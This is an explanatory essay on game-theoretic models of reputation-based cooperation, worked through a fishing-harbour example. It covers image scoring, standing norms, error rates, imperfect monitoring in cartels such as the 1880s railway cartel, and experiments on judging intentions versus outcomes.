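# Reputation-based cooperation among agents when reputation depends on outcomes

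## How does reputation make cooperation pay, and on what can it rest?

Reputation-based cooperation is cooperation that people or other agents keep up because others will hear of it and treat them better for it. For example, a fisher tows in a stranger's boat, people at the harbour hear about it, and one of them tows hers when her engine fails. An agent's reputation, or standing, is a rating by others that affects how they treat it. Biologists and economists have built a large mathematical theory of this kind of cooperation, mainly to explain why humans help people they will never meet again, and computer scientists now apply it to groups of AI agents.

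Nearly all of that theory assumes that observers rate people by seeing and judging what they do. In practice, people also earn reputation from the results of their actions, such as profits, votes, victories or the size of a catch. The difference matters most when someone who keeps a rule gets worse visible results than someone who breaks it.

For example, two fishers, Marta and Joel, work the same bay under a quota of ten crates a week. Either could land eleven, but Marta stops at ten and Joel goes over the quota.

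### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Suppose the eleventh crate is worth 1 to whoever lands it, but leaving those fish to spawn raises the other fisher's later catches by 3. If Marta and Joel both keep to the quota, each gives up 1 and gains 3, for a net gain of 2. If neither does, both get 0. If only Marta does, she loses 1 and Joel gains 3. Whatever Joel does, Marta gets 1 more by landing the extra crate, and the same is true for Joel, so if both are self-interested, they each get 0 when they could have had 2. Game theorists call a game with payoffs in this order a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping to the quota is cooperation, and exceeding it is defection.

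In the donation game, only one side chooses. A donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c*, or do nothing. If Joel's engine dies offshore, and a tow costs Marta 1 in fuel and lost fishing but saves him 3, then *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. The quota problem amounts to two donation games at once. Most of the theory uses the donation game because it is so simple, which matters later.

If the two never deal with each other again and nobody is watching, Marta has no selfish reason to tow. She has one if they are likely to meet again, because the other can then help her or refuse to, which is called direct reciprocity. Suppose that each fisher cooperates until the other defects and never again afterwards, a strategy known as grim trigger. Let δ be the weight that a player gives to the next period compared with this one. In the quota game, steady cooperation is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …,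 or 2/(1 − δ), while cheating brings 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is worth more if δ is above 1/3, which is *c*/*b*.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive the same threshold for agents that learn by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that earned a reward. They also find that learning grim trigger is fragile when the agents weigh the future heavily and rarely explore. Their learners settle more reliably on "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a pair that has fallen into mutual defection returns to cooperation on the next move. Because this punishment is shorter than grim trigger's, agents must give the future more weight for cooperation to last, and the threshold rises to *c*/(*b* − *c*), which is 1/2 with the numbers above.

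### Image scoring, and what is wrong with it

In a large harbour, Marta may tow a boat that she will never see again. Third parties can still repay her through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who are known to have helped others. This requires some way for news of past behaviour to spread, such as gossip or a list on the harbour wall.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund gave the idea its simplest mathematical form in 1998 and called it image scoring. Players who help get a good score, players who refuse get a bad one, and players called discriminators help only those with a good score. Suppose a donor knows the score of the person who needs help with probability *q*, and helps if the score is unknown. Someone who always helps gains 3 from each tow received and loses 1 on each tow given, for a net of 2. Someone who never helps gains 3 only when the donor doesn't know their score,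 which averages 3(1 − *q*). Helping is therefore better if *q* exceeds 1/3, which is again *c*/*b*. If half the harbour knows Marta's record, refusing tows earns her 1.5 on average, less than the 2 she would get by helping. If only a quarter knows it, refusing earns her 2.25, which is more. For agents that discount the future, Geng and colleagues get the combined condition δ*q* > *c*/*b*, so more patience can partly make up for less gossip, and vice versa.

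A problem arises when Marta finds Joel adrift and Joel left another boat to drift last week. The system depends on her refusing to tow him. But an image score records only that she refused, so her own score falls as far as if she had refused a generous skipper. Refusing Joel saves her 1 today and loses her 3 later with chance *q*, the same terms that persuaded her to help good fishers. So if reputation is strong enough to make her tow them, it also makes her tow Joel, and once everybody tows Joel, his bad score does him no harm.

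*Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) makes the point formally. A partner's image has no effect on an agent's own future, so helping some partners and refusing others can be a best choice only if the agent is indifferent between helping and refusing. If behaviour drifts, nothing restores such an equilibrium. The condition of Geng and colleagues does not address this problem, because the agents in their simulation refuse bad recipients automatically and learn only how to treat good ones.

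Accidents also do harm. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that later theorists, including Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when players sometimes fail to give the help they intended. If Marta's tow rope snaps, her score turns bad. The next skipper then refuses to help her, as the rule requires, and that refusal makes his score bad too.

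One partial repair keeps the simple score but forgives refusals at random. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) analyse this "generous scoring", which Schmid and colleagues had proposed, in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Without errors, the right rate of forgiveness is 1 − *c*/*b*, here two refusals in three. An agent who refuses then loses a benefit of 3 with probability 1/3, an expected loss equal to the cost of a tow. Agents therefore do equally well whether they follow the discriminator's strategy or deviate from it.

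Despite its faults, image scoring may be the rule a judge uses by default when given no special instructions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate actions in a three-player game. Told only the set-up and the players' standing, both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection in nearly every context.

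### Standing rules and the leading eight

The obvious remedy is to judge Marta's refusal by the reputation of the person she refused. Rules that do this are called standing rules, or second-order norms, because the judge considers the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, compare the four rules most common in the literature. All four judge it good to help a recipient in good standing and bad to refuse one. They differ in how they judge donors who help or refuse a recipient in bad standing, such as Joel.

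| Rule | Donor who helps a bad recipient | Donor who refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | good | bad |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | good |
| Stern judging | bad | good |

If Joel has a bad reputation, Marta can leave him adrift and keep her good reputation under either simple standing or stern judging. Under stern judging, towing him would give her a bad reputation.

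In the 2000s, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa systematically searched rules for judging donors that also take the donor's own reputation into account. There are 256 such rules, which they combined with the 16 ways a donor can act on its own reputation and the recipient's. Of the 4,096 combinations, only eight both kept cooperation high and withstood rare newcomers who behaved differently. Most later work starts from these "leading eight".

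Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, summarise what the eight rules have in common. Good donors help good recipients and stay good, while anybody who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good. A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. The rules differ in how they judge three cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps another bad one, and a bad donor who refuses another bad one. Two possible judgments in each case make eight rules. Murase and Hilbe also show why refusing the bad is essential. In a harbour where almost everybody is in good standing, if skippers towed the bad as readily as the good, a good reputation would be worthless and nobody would have a reason to earn one by helping.

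How much is a good reputation worth, then? Write ΔV for the value of good standing over bad. Glynatsi and colleagues work it out for every rule of this family and find that under simple standing and stern judging it equals *b*: a good name is worth one extra tow. Helping a good recipient is the best choice when

(chance of good standing after helping − chance of good standing after refusing) × ΔV > *c*.

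Without errors the bracket is 1, and the condition is just *b* > *c*, or 3 > 1. The inequality applies far beyond these models. Reputation supports an act to the extent that the act improves one's chance of being well rated, multiplied by what the rating brings. ΔV is higher under rules that make bad standing last longer and lower under rules that make it easy to shed. Murase and Hilbe find sixteen further stable norms in which bad donors redeem themselves at no cost by refusing to help, and these norms need a benefit of more than twice the cost.

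### What a simple record can do

Standing rules require more information than they first appear to. To know whether Marta was justified in refusing Joel, one has to know Joel's standing, which depends on whom he refused and on those people's standing, and so on back. Clark and colleagues object that few societies can supply such information. They ask how much cooperation a record of only a person's own acts can support.

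A player's record is a count of their defections. A player is in good standing while the count is below some number *K*, and two players cooperate if and only if both are in good standing. Noise sometimes adds a defection to the record of a player who cooperated. If *K* is too low, these errors put almost every player who lives long enough in bad standing, while if it is too high, a player with no recorded defections can defect for a long time before losing good standing.

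Whether this works depends on the game's payoffs. A mark reduces Marta's later payoffs by the same amount whoever her partner was. She will cooperate with a partner in good standing only if that reduction is larger than what she would gain by defecting on a cooperator. She will defect on a partner in bad standing only if it is smaller than what she would lose by cooperating with a defector. Call these two amounts *g*<sub>C</sub> and *g*<sub>D</sub>, each measured relative to the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (Clark and colleagues write *g* and *l*). A mark can meet both conditions only if *g*<sub>C</sub> is smaller than *g*<sub>D</sub>. In the quota game above, both equal 1/2, and the two are always equal when the game is a pair of donation games. Clark and colleagues show that records of this kind then support no robust cooperation.

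Suppose instead that Marta loses 5 when she keeps to the quota and the other fisher doesn't, because an overfisher's gear also ruins the ground she spared. Then *g*<sub>C</sub> is still 0.5, but *g*<sub>D</sub> is 2.5. The exact requirement for the counting strategy, *g*<sub>C</sub> < *g*<sub>D</sub>/(1 + *g*<sub>D</sub>), is now met, since 0.5 < 0.71. When lives are long and noise is rare, 0.71 is also the largest share of the population that can be cooperating, and the rest have used up their allowance. Letting good deeds improve the record does not raise this maximum.

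Simple records sustain cooperation when a lone cooperator suffers a large loss, but a community needs richer information when the loss from cooperating is the same whatever the partner does. Someone who keeps a single public list of reputations can supply that information, since each new judgement requires only the act and the reputations already listed. The theory of the leading eight assumes something like this list, and its results depend heavily on that assumption.

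### Errors

Two kinds of error recur in this literature. An execution error occurs when a donor tries to help but fails. For example, Marta means to tow Joel, but the rope snaps and he drifts. People in the harbour then hear a true account of what happened but misjudge her intentions. An assessment error occurs when a judge labels somebody who helped "bad" or somebody who did not help "good".

Glynatsi and colleagues give the exact toll of each under simple standing and stern judging. Let μ<sub>e</sub> be the rate of execution errors, μ the rate of assessment errors and ε the chance that a refusal passes for help, for instance because the refuser lied about it. Cooperation is stable if

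*b*/*c* > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μ<sub>e</sub>)(1 − ε)].

With all three rates at 10 per cent, the benefit must exceed 1.54 times the cost, and the example's ratio of 3 is well above that. With all three at 25 per cent, it must exceed 3.56 times the cost, so cooperation fails. Taken alone, assessment errors do twice as much damage as execution errors. Cooperation in the harbour can survive failed tows up to a rate of two in three, but wrong verdicts only up to one in three. The factor of 2 arises because wrong verdicts both lower the standing of those who helped and raise the standing of those who refused, and only the gap between the two makes helping worthwhile.

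Wei and colleagues study undeserved bad marks and undeserved good marks separately, in games where three players contribute to a common pool. Accidental defection does much the same damage as an undeserved bad mark, since it hurts mainly through the bad mark that follows it. Undeserved good marks keep everyone's rating up but hide the defectors. Under some of the rules studied, if too few people are in good standing, those in bad standing never meet enough good partners to redeem themselves, and the whole population falls into bad standing and stays there. In that case, a few undeserved good marks can help the population recover.

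More generally, Murase and Hilbe find that the norms that recover fastest from a mistake need the largest benefit from cooperation to be stable. In a harbour where people forgive quickly, a helper whose rope snaps soon regains a good reputation, but someone who refuses to help also loses less standing.

All these figures are for a population that shares one opinion of each person, so everyone shares any error. Errors do more harm when opinions are private. If Marta has heard that Joel is bad and the onlookers have not, they see her refuse to help someone they think is good, and her justified refusal counts against her. Kessinger and colleagues note that cooperation tends to collapse when each individual keeps a separate view of everybody else. In their model, people gossip within groups, and each group judges independently. Even when all the groups use the same rule, cooperation weakens rapidly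 as the number of groups grows, unless people deal mostly with their own group.

### Where the theory stands in 2026

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) provide the most complete survey so far in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. They tested all 1,048,576 pairings of a rule for acting with a rule for judging, letting judges use both players' reputations and actions, which is everything visible in a single encounter. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they studied the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, and the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other.

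A cluster of 1,024 pairings stood out as both highly cooperative and highly stable. In each of them, players in good standing help the good and refuse the bad, and judges call good exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes, a property Peña and colleagues call consistency. Only two of the leading eight have it. When errors are rare, all eight are stable in every prisoner's dilemma, so the older result still holds for that game, but only one of them, known as consistent standing, is stable in all three types of game. It adds contrition, meaning that a player in bad standing cooperates even with a bad partner to make amends.

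Wei and colleagues find that in groups of three or more, the most robust rules have good players help only when all their partners are good. The intuitive extension of the leading eight, in which good players withhold help only when all their partners are bad, lets free riders benefit as long as one partner is good.

Both papers keep the assumption of a single public verdict on each person and assume that everybody applies the same norm. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that, in experiments, norms vary from one individual to the next. The theory is therefore well worked out for communities that share one set of verdicts and one norm, but much less settled for real ones.

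### Helping and holding back

Towing a boat and stopping at ten crates each lower a person's own payoff by 1 and raise somebody else's by 3, but they follow different norms. Towing follows a norm of cooperation, which requires people to help others at a loss to themselves. Stopping at ten crates follows a norm of restraint, which forbids taking an available advantage. The two norms can work quite differently under a reputation system even when the payoffs are identical.

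Marta can tow one skipper and refuse another, and the leading eight depend on her doing so. She cannot target her fishing in the same way, because the fish she leaves in the water are available to everybody. If she answers Joel's quota violation with one of her own, she punishes every boat in the bay. A community that wants to enforce a quota by reputation will therefore normally have to withhold something else that it can deny to one person, such as tows, credit or a berth.

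Restraint is also harder to observe than help, because at least the recipient sees help, while restraint is the absence of an act. If Marta lands ten crates of fish, she may have stopped at the limit or she may not be skilled enough to catch more, and an observer who sees only the crates cannot tell which.

Giving a tow takes Marta some fuel and an hour or two, while restraint directly reduces her catch, which buyers, banks and rival fishers use to compare boats. If anyone judges her standing by her catch, restraint loses her both fish and standing.

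### Four things that a reputation can rest on

In all the models above, the judge knows about actions and reputations but not what the donor earned. Reputation in these models is conduct-based, meaning that it depends on what an agent did. Under it, Marta is good and Joel is bad, because she kept to the quota and he broke it. Conduct-based reputation can also reward defection. One of the consistent systems that Peña and colleagues describe lets a player in bad standing recover by defecting on whoever comes next, and they liken it to cultures of honour. Reputation in that system is still conduct-based because it depends on acts, whichever acts are good under the norm.

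People in a harbour might instead try to judge intentions, which differ from conduct when there are execution errors. If Marta's scale is faulty and she lands eleven crates believing them to be ten, she commits a violation without intending to. If Joel sets out to take eleven but a torn net leaves him with nine, his log shows no violation. A judge who could see intentions would excuse her and blame him, and would avoid the damage that accidents do in the models. Nobody can see intentions, so people infer them from patterns of behaviour. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* simulates agents that do this. Ten players, some selfish, some altruistic and some reciprocating, never meet the same partner twice but watch one another's choices, and the reciprocators work out each player's type from a handful of observations. Such inference helps with accidents like snapped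 ropes, but it works less well if Joel knows that others are drawing inferences and has an excuse ready each time.

Outcome-based reputation depends on the results an agent gets, whatever it did to get them. The fish buyer at the quay rates boats by the number of crates they land, however the fish were caught. The effect on Marta, who keeps to the quota, depends on how many crates the buyer expects from a reliable boat. If the buyer expects nine a week, both boats pass, and keeping to the quota doesn't hurt her reputation. If the buyer expects eleven, only a boat that breaks the quota can pass. Results also vary with weather and luck, so they are noisy evidence of conduct.

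When reputation depends on rank, only doing better than rivals counts. Suppose the harbour honours its top boat each season. Marta can't win the honour if Joel lands one crate more than she does, whether they land ten and eleven crates or a hundred and a hundred and one. An absolute standard can recognise every boat that meets it, whereas a boat can take the top place only by keeping another out of it.

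Most people have several of these ratings at once. Marta may be well thought of in the fishers' hall, where people know who kept to the quota, and poorly thought of at the auction, where they know only who landed what. Which rating governs her behaviour depends on who controls the things she needs. If the hall's good opinion brings her tows and a berth, she has a reason to stop at ten crates, and the more it brings, the stronger the reason. The honour for the top boat has the opposite effect. Stopping at ten lowers her chance of winning it, so the more the honour is worth to her, the more reason she has to land an eleventh.

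## Can cooperation survive when others see only the results?

Suppose a second harbour rule requires boats to land each day's catch the same night. A skipper who stays out longer earns an extra 1 a week, even after allowing for spoiled fish. The fish buyer cannot tell when the fish were caught. She inspects each load on the quay and, if it is sound, gives the skipper good standing for the following week.

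Her rating is based on outcomes, but it differs from a rating by number of crates, which made boats that kept the quota look worse. Coming home at night makes a skipper more likely to land sound fish, so the condition of the load is evidence of what the skipper did. Economists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that others see only a noisy sign of an agent's conduct.

### How much must good standing be worth?

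The condition below is a simple illustration in the style of repeated-game models, not a published result. Here restraint means coming home and violation means staying out. Let *s*<sub>R</sub> be the chance of success after restraint, *s*<sub>V</sub> the chance of success after violation, and *g* the immediate gain from violation. As before, δ is the weight given to the next period and ΔV is the value of good standing over bad.

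If Marta comes home at night, she starts next week in good standing with chance *s*<sub>R</sub>. If she stays out, she is richer by *g* and starts next week in good standing with chance *s*<sub>V</sub>. Coming home is at least as good for her if

δ(*s*<sub>R</sub> − *s*<sub>V</sub>)ΔV ≥ *g*.

Say that loads are sound in 80 per cent of weeks when the boat comes home and in 50 per cent when it stays out, with *g* = 1 and δ = 0.9. Good standing must then be worth at least 1/(0.9 × 0.3), or 3.70. If the buyer could see when the boat came home, the bracket would be 1 and a value of 1.11 would be enough. So judging by results makes the required value more than three times as large. It also costs Marta her good standing one week in five when she has done nothing wrong. (If violation made success likelier, the bracket would be negative, and no value of good standing could satisfy the condition.)

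The premium needed to give good standing a value of 3.70 depends on the buyer's rule. Suppose good standing earns a skipper a premium of *w* a week. Under the buyer's present rule, one sound load restores a bad name, so good standing is worth one week's premium and *w* must be 3.70. If the buyer instead never forgave a spoiled load, a skipper with a bad name would have no reason to come home, and would stay out every week for the extra 1. Good standing would then be worth (*w* − 1)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.57(*w* − 1), and a premium of 2.04 would be enough. But an honest skipper would keep her good name for only five weeks on average before an unlucky load ended it for ever. If the buyer could see conduct perfectly, the unforgiving rule would never harm an honest skipper, and a premium of 1.11 would be enough. Noise therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain both by narrowing the gap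 between the two chances and by shortening the time for which an honest agent can enjoy a good reputation.

The buyer might wait for more evidence. If she reviews ten weeks at a time and asks for seven sound loads, a skipper who always comes home passes 88 per cent of reviews and one who always stays out passes 17 per cent. But Marta can keep track of her results during the review. Once she has seven sound loads, she can stay out for the remaining weeks at no risk, and once four have spoiled, she can no longer pass, so the review gives her no reason to come home. A longer review also delays the reward, which makes it worth less to anyone who discounts the future.

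### Price wars with nobody to blame

The fish buyer at least knows whose load went bad, but in many settings everyone sees a single result that they all affected, such as the price of fish at auction or the size of next year's stock.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit output to keep the price up. The agreement harms customers, but among the members it is a norm of restraint, and each firm could earn more by secretly breaking it. A firm knows its own output and the market price but not what the others produced. Demand also varies for reasons nobody observes, so a low price may mean that a firm cheated or that demand fell.

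The firms settle on a trigger price. While the price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition, a price war, for a fixed number of weeks before restricting output again. A firm that produces a little extra gains a little now but makes a price war a little more likely. The restricted shares are stable when, for every firm, the immediate gain from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war. This is the same comparison as in the fish buyer's case, with the loss from a price war replacing the loss of standing.

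In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this because it can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce. When the price drops, the firms all know that weak demand caused it, but they still start a price war. Green and Porter explain that if the firms let low prices pass whenever they believed everybody had behaved, overproducing would carry no risk, and each firm would start doing it. The price war deters cheating only if it follows a low price whether or not anyone cheated.

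In an example from Green and Porter, a cartel whose members all comply still has a 2.5 per cent chance each week of setting off a ten-week price war. The firms therefore spend about ten weeks in every fifty in price wars, even though none of them has cheated. They can make wars rarer by restricting output less, because each firm then has less to gain from cheating and a weaker deterrent is enough, but this also lowers their profit in the weeks without a war.

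The model also depends on the firms being unable to punish one firm alone. They all sell the same good at one price, so they can punish a suspect only by lowering the price for everyone, much as Marta can respond to Joel's overfishing only by overfishing herself.

### The railway cartel

Green and Porter's model implies that recurring price wars may help sustain a cartel, whereas economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was collapsing. They suggested the American railways of the 1880s as an example. The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the railways' prices. He rejected that hypothesis in favour of a model in which the railways switched between colluding and competing.

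Ellison, an MIT economist who later retested the data, said in a 2022 lecture that the rate averaged 28 cents per hundred pounds in the cooperative weeks and 16 cents in the price wars. At the start of the first war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week, more than any plausible change in the cost of running a train could explain. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that Porter's estimates put the cartel in its cooperative phase for 246 of the 328 weeks. Reports from the time, which Porter thought less reliable, give only 203.

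So the railways did alternate between two kinds of behaviour, but it is harder to show that they did so for Green and Porter's reason. For one thing, the railways saw different things from the firms in the model. Albert Fink, the consultant who ran the cartel, hired men to count the grain cars leaving Chicago, so everybody knew how much each line carried. But a railway could hide a discount to a shipper, so unusually heavy traffic, rather than a low price, was the sign that raised suspicion.

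In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) looked for such signs and found some support for the theory. Price wars came in unbroken stretches, as the theory predicts, and were somewhat more likely to begin after total traffic had been surprisingly high or one line had taken an unusually large share. But these effects were only marginally significant and too weak to deter cheating. By Ellison's account, a line that cheated could gain about 10 per cent in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so cheating was in its interest. He also found suggestive evidence that some lines did cheat. Fink may have been too slow to punish, or he may have used a trigger that the data don't record, but it is difficult to tell from only 8 to 11 price wars.

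Mariuzzo and Walsh come closer to the original story. They used grain prices in Chicago and New York to measure surprises in the grain market, and found that these surprises set off the unstable periods, while unusual changes in one railway's market share did not. If they are right, the railways were mostly punishing one another for changes in the grain market. *The JEC Revisited* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the railways were heavily in debt. It notes that a cartel of express companies, all of them creditors, had no breakdowns in the same period. That comparison involves only two cartels, but it suggests that a need for cash may be enough to start a price war, whether or not firms can monitor one another.

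The case is good evidence that members of a group can keep returning to restraint after repeated breakdowns, and that they suffer heavy losses from those breakdowns. It is weaker evidence that the breakdowns deterred them from cheating.

### Does patience solve the problem?

Patient players can nearly always sustain cooperation under perfect monitoring, because a distant punishment is enough to deter them from defecting. When monitoring is noisy, the noise sometimes causes losses that no amount of patience can remove.

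Suppose Marta and Joel own a boat together. Each week, each privately decides whether to do a share of the upkeep, which costs 4, and afterward they see only whether that week's trip succeeded. The trip succeeds with probability 0.8 if both do their share, 0.5 if only one does and 0.2 if neither does, and a success is worth 10 to each owner. If both do their share, each expects 10 × 0.8 − 4, or 4 a week. If only Marta skips, she expects 10 × 0.5, or 5, so she gains 1 by skipping. If both skip, each expects only 2.

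To deter skipping, a failed trip must cost each owner something in the future. Skipping raises the chance of failure by 0.3, so the future loss, measured in today's terms, has to be at least 1/0.3, or 3.33. But trips fail one week in five even when both owners do their share, so the loss costs each of them 0.2 × 3.33, or 0.67, in an average week. If the two stand or fall together, the most either can expect is 3.33 a week instead of 4, and a third of what they could have gained from cooperating is gone. In general, the best they can do is

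*v* − *g*(1 − *s*<sub>R</sub>)/(*s*<sub>R</sub> − *s*<sub>V</sub>),

where *v* is the payoff when both do their share and nobody needs punishing.

The discount factor δ doesn't appear in this formula. More patient owners can create a given total loss with a smaller weekly punishment, but they still need the same total, and accidents trigger it just as often. Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin published an example of this in 1986. In their partnership game, every equilibrium falls short of the efficient outcome, and the gap doesn't approach zero as the partners become more patient.

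The difficulty is that a failed trip is equally strong evidence against both owners. Suppose instead that Joel looks after the engine and Marta looks after the ice. Engine trouble becomes more likely if Joel skips his work, and spoiled fish becomes more likely if Marta skips hers. Neither problem proves neglect, since engines sometimes fail despite good care, but the owners can now respond to each problem differently. After engine trouble, Joel gives Marta part of his share of future earnings, and after spoiled fish, she gives him part of hers. Each has a reason to do the upkeep, and no money is lost because the penalty goes to the other owner.

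Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin turned this idea into a general theorem in 1994. In plain words, their main condition is that, over time, Joel's shirking would leave a different statistical pattern in the results from Marta's, and each player's different ways of misbehaving would leave different patterns too. If the results meet this condition, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation without seeing what anyone else did. The single market price in Green and Porter's model doesn't meet it, because an extra ton from any firm lowers the price by the same amount.

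This is a strong reason to keep individual records. A harbour that blames everybody for a thin fish stock destroys value whenever the shortage has natural causes. If it can trace results to boats, even roughly, it can instead move a berth or a line of credit from one skipper to another, and the community as a whole loses little.

### Reputations that fade

In the models so far, reputation is a label that observers attach according to a rule. In other models, it is a belief about what sort of person someone is. For example, the buyer might think Marta is either a skipper who always comes home or an opportunist who stays out whenever it benefits her.

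The chances of a sound load are again 80 and 50 per cent, and the buyer expects an opportunist to stay out every week. If she starts out 50 per cent confident in Marta, one spoiled load lowers her confidence to 29 per cent. If she starts at 99 per cent, a spoiled load lowers it only to 97.5 per cent, because she attributes the spoilage to bad luck. A skipper with an excellent reputation can therefore stay out now and then with very little damage to it.

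An opportunist who has built up such a reputation will notice this and start to use her reputation up. But half her loads now go bad instead of a fifth, and the buyer has a record of them. With these numbers, the buyer's confidence in a skipper who stays out every week typically falls from 99 per cent to 50 per cent in about twenty-one weeks.

Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved a general version of this in 2004. When others see only noisy signs of conduct, a long-lived player can't keep a reputation forever if that reputation is the player's only reason to behave that way. The player may profit greatly from the false reputation for a long time, but observers eventually learn the truth. The result doesn't apply to a skipper who comes home out of conviction, because the evidence keeps supporting her reputation.

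The result assumes that the person behind the record stays the same. A skipper can safely cheat a buyer who is nearly certain of him, because one bad load barely changes her opinion. If boats sometimes change hands without her knowing, she can never be that certain, and a bad load always damages the skipper's reputation. So some continuing doubt may help to keep people honest.

### Reputations that do harm

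Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki described a worse possibility in 2003, in which a good person's concern for reputation destroys all trade. In their example, half the cars brought to a mechanic need a new engine, the others need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Say the right repair is worth 2 to the customer and the wrong one costs 3. Most mechanics want to do the right repair, but a few always replace the engine. Customers can find out which repairs a mechanic has done but not which ones the cars needed.

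Each engine a mechanic replaces makes him look a little more like a bad one. Suppose customers would give up on a good mechanic if they became suspicious enough, and one more engine replacement would make them that suspicious. If the next car really needs an engine, he will do a tune-up instead, because he would lose all his future business by replacing the engine. But a mechanic who does only tune-ups is worth −0.5 to the average customer, so customers who understand his position already stay away before he replaces another engine.

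The mechanic now loses his customers one engine replacement sooner, so a good mechanic who is one replacement away from this new limit has the same reason to avoid replacing engines. If mechanics care enough about future business, the argument repeats until even a slight initial suspicion keeps all customers away. A good mechanic who didn't care about his reputation would do the right repair and stay in business.

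In this example, people see conduct but not the circumstances that justified it. Image scoring had the same problem. The right act looks bad, so people who want to look good have a reason to avoid it. Information about results would help a little. If customers heard which cars broke down again soon after a tune-up, a mechanic would have less to gain from refusing to replace a worn-out engine. So a community that already sees conduct may still do better if it also sees outcomes.

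### What people do when they can see intentions

All these problems arise because an observer can't separate bad conduct from bad luck. *It's the thought that counts* (Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber, 2015) tested what happens when observers can tell the two apart. Pairs of participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, the pair had a 7/8 chance of playing another. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner either 3 or 8 points, depending on the session, and defecting gave nothing. In most sessions, the computer reversed a player's chosen move with probability 1/8.

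Some participants learned both what their partner had chosen and what the computer had carried out. Others learned only what the computer had carried out, and a third group played without errors. The study included 338 people, some of them in control sessions from an earlier study. Cooperation rates over the last four games were as follows:

| Benefit to partner | Intentions visible | Intentions hidden | No errors |
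|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 60% | 32% | 49% |
| 8 points | 75% | 59% | 78% |

When people could see intentions, cooperation returned to roughly the level reached without errors. The effect was larger when the benefit was low, as expected from theory. With a benefit of 3 and hidden intentions, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and always defecting earned the most. When intentions were visible, always defecting earned 4.1 points on average, while strategies that cooperated until the partner chose to defect earned 5.5.

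Most participants judged their partners by intention. When the partner's choice and the resulting move differed, 82 per cent of responses matched the choice. Rand and colleagues also estimated which strategies participants used. Strategies that ignored outcomes accounted for 77 per cent when the benefit was low and 69 per cent when it was high, while strategies based only on outcomes accounted for 4 and 13 per cent.

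The remaining 19 per cent in each case used both kinds of information. At the low benefit, most of this group were punitive. They held an accidental defection against a partner who had meant to cooperate, and gave no credit for accidental cooperation. At the high benefit, they were tolerant, and excused an attempted defection if it had accidentally turned into cooperation. Rand and colleagues suggest that tolerance makes sense when returning to cooperation would bring a large gain. They are less sure about the punitive players, who may have disliked earning less than their partner or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first.

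When intentions were hidden, people apparently tried to infer them from the record. When the benefit was high, 81 per cent of their cooperative strategies let a first defection pass, against 59 per cent when intentions were visible. They also used strategies with longer memories. This is sensible under noise, and it kept some cooperation going, but it also lets cheats defect some of the time without retaliation.

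Rand and colleagues contrast these results with games that people play only once, where outcomes seem to matter more. In one such experiment they cite, no participant went by intentions alone, and 37 per cent went by outcomes alone. The difference suggests that the prospect of dealing with someone again makes people care more about what that person meant to do. However, participants in the repeated game didn't learn to ignore outcomes with experience, and if anything, more of them took outcomes into account in the later games.

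### When intentions are only a claim

In this experiment, the computer reported each player's intention truthfully. In a real harbour, people have a reason to lie about their intentions, because a reputation for good ones is worth having. Joel, for example, can say that his engine failed on the way home when he actually stayed out to fish.

The same three researchers and Antonio Arechar published a follow-up in 2017 in which players could tell their partner what they had meant to do, but nobody verified it. Most people told the truth, even though there was no penalty for lying. Their messages raised cooperation only when the return to cooperating was high enough that players already had a selfish reason to cooperate. This is encouraging for communities that are working well, where apologies are usually sincere and others can safely believe them. It offers little to communities in which people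 gain by cheating, because excuses are hardest to believe there, even though they would be most useful.

The other argument for judging by results is that it makes people careful. Suppose Marta's old tow rope fails on 20 per cent of tows, and a new one would fail on 5 per cent at an extra cost of 0.2 per tow. If people in the harbour judge her by whether she meant to help, she keeps her good standing either way and has no selfish reason to buy the new rope. If they judge her by whether the stranded boat got home, the new rope saves her good standing in 15 per cent of tows. With good standing worth 3, as in the simplest models of indirect reciprocity, that is worth 0.45 per tow to her, so she buys the rope. A successful tow is also worth 3 to the stranded skipper, so her incentive equals his benefit. Strict liability in law works in a similar way, since people must pay for the harm they cause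 whether or not they were at fault. Judges don't need to know anything about ropes, and the same incentive applies to every other precaution Marta could take, including those nobody else would think of.

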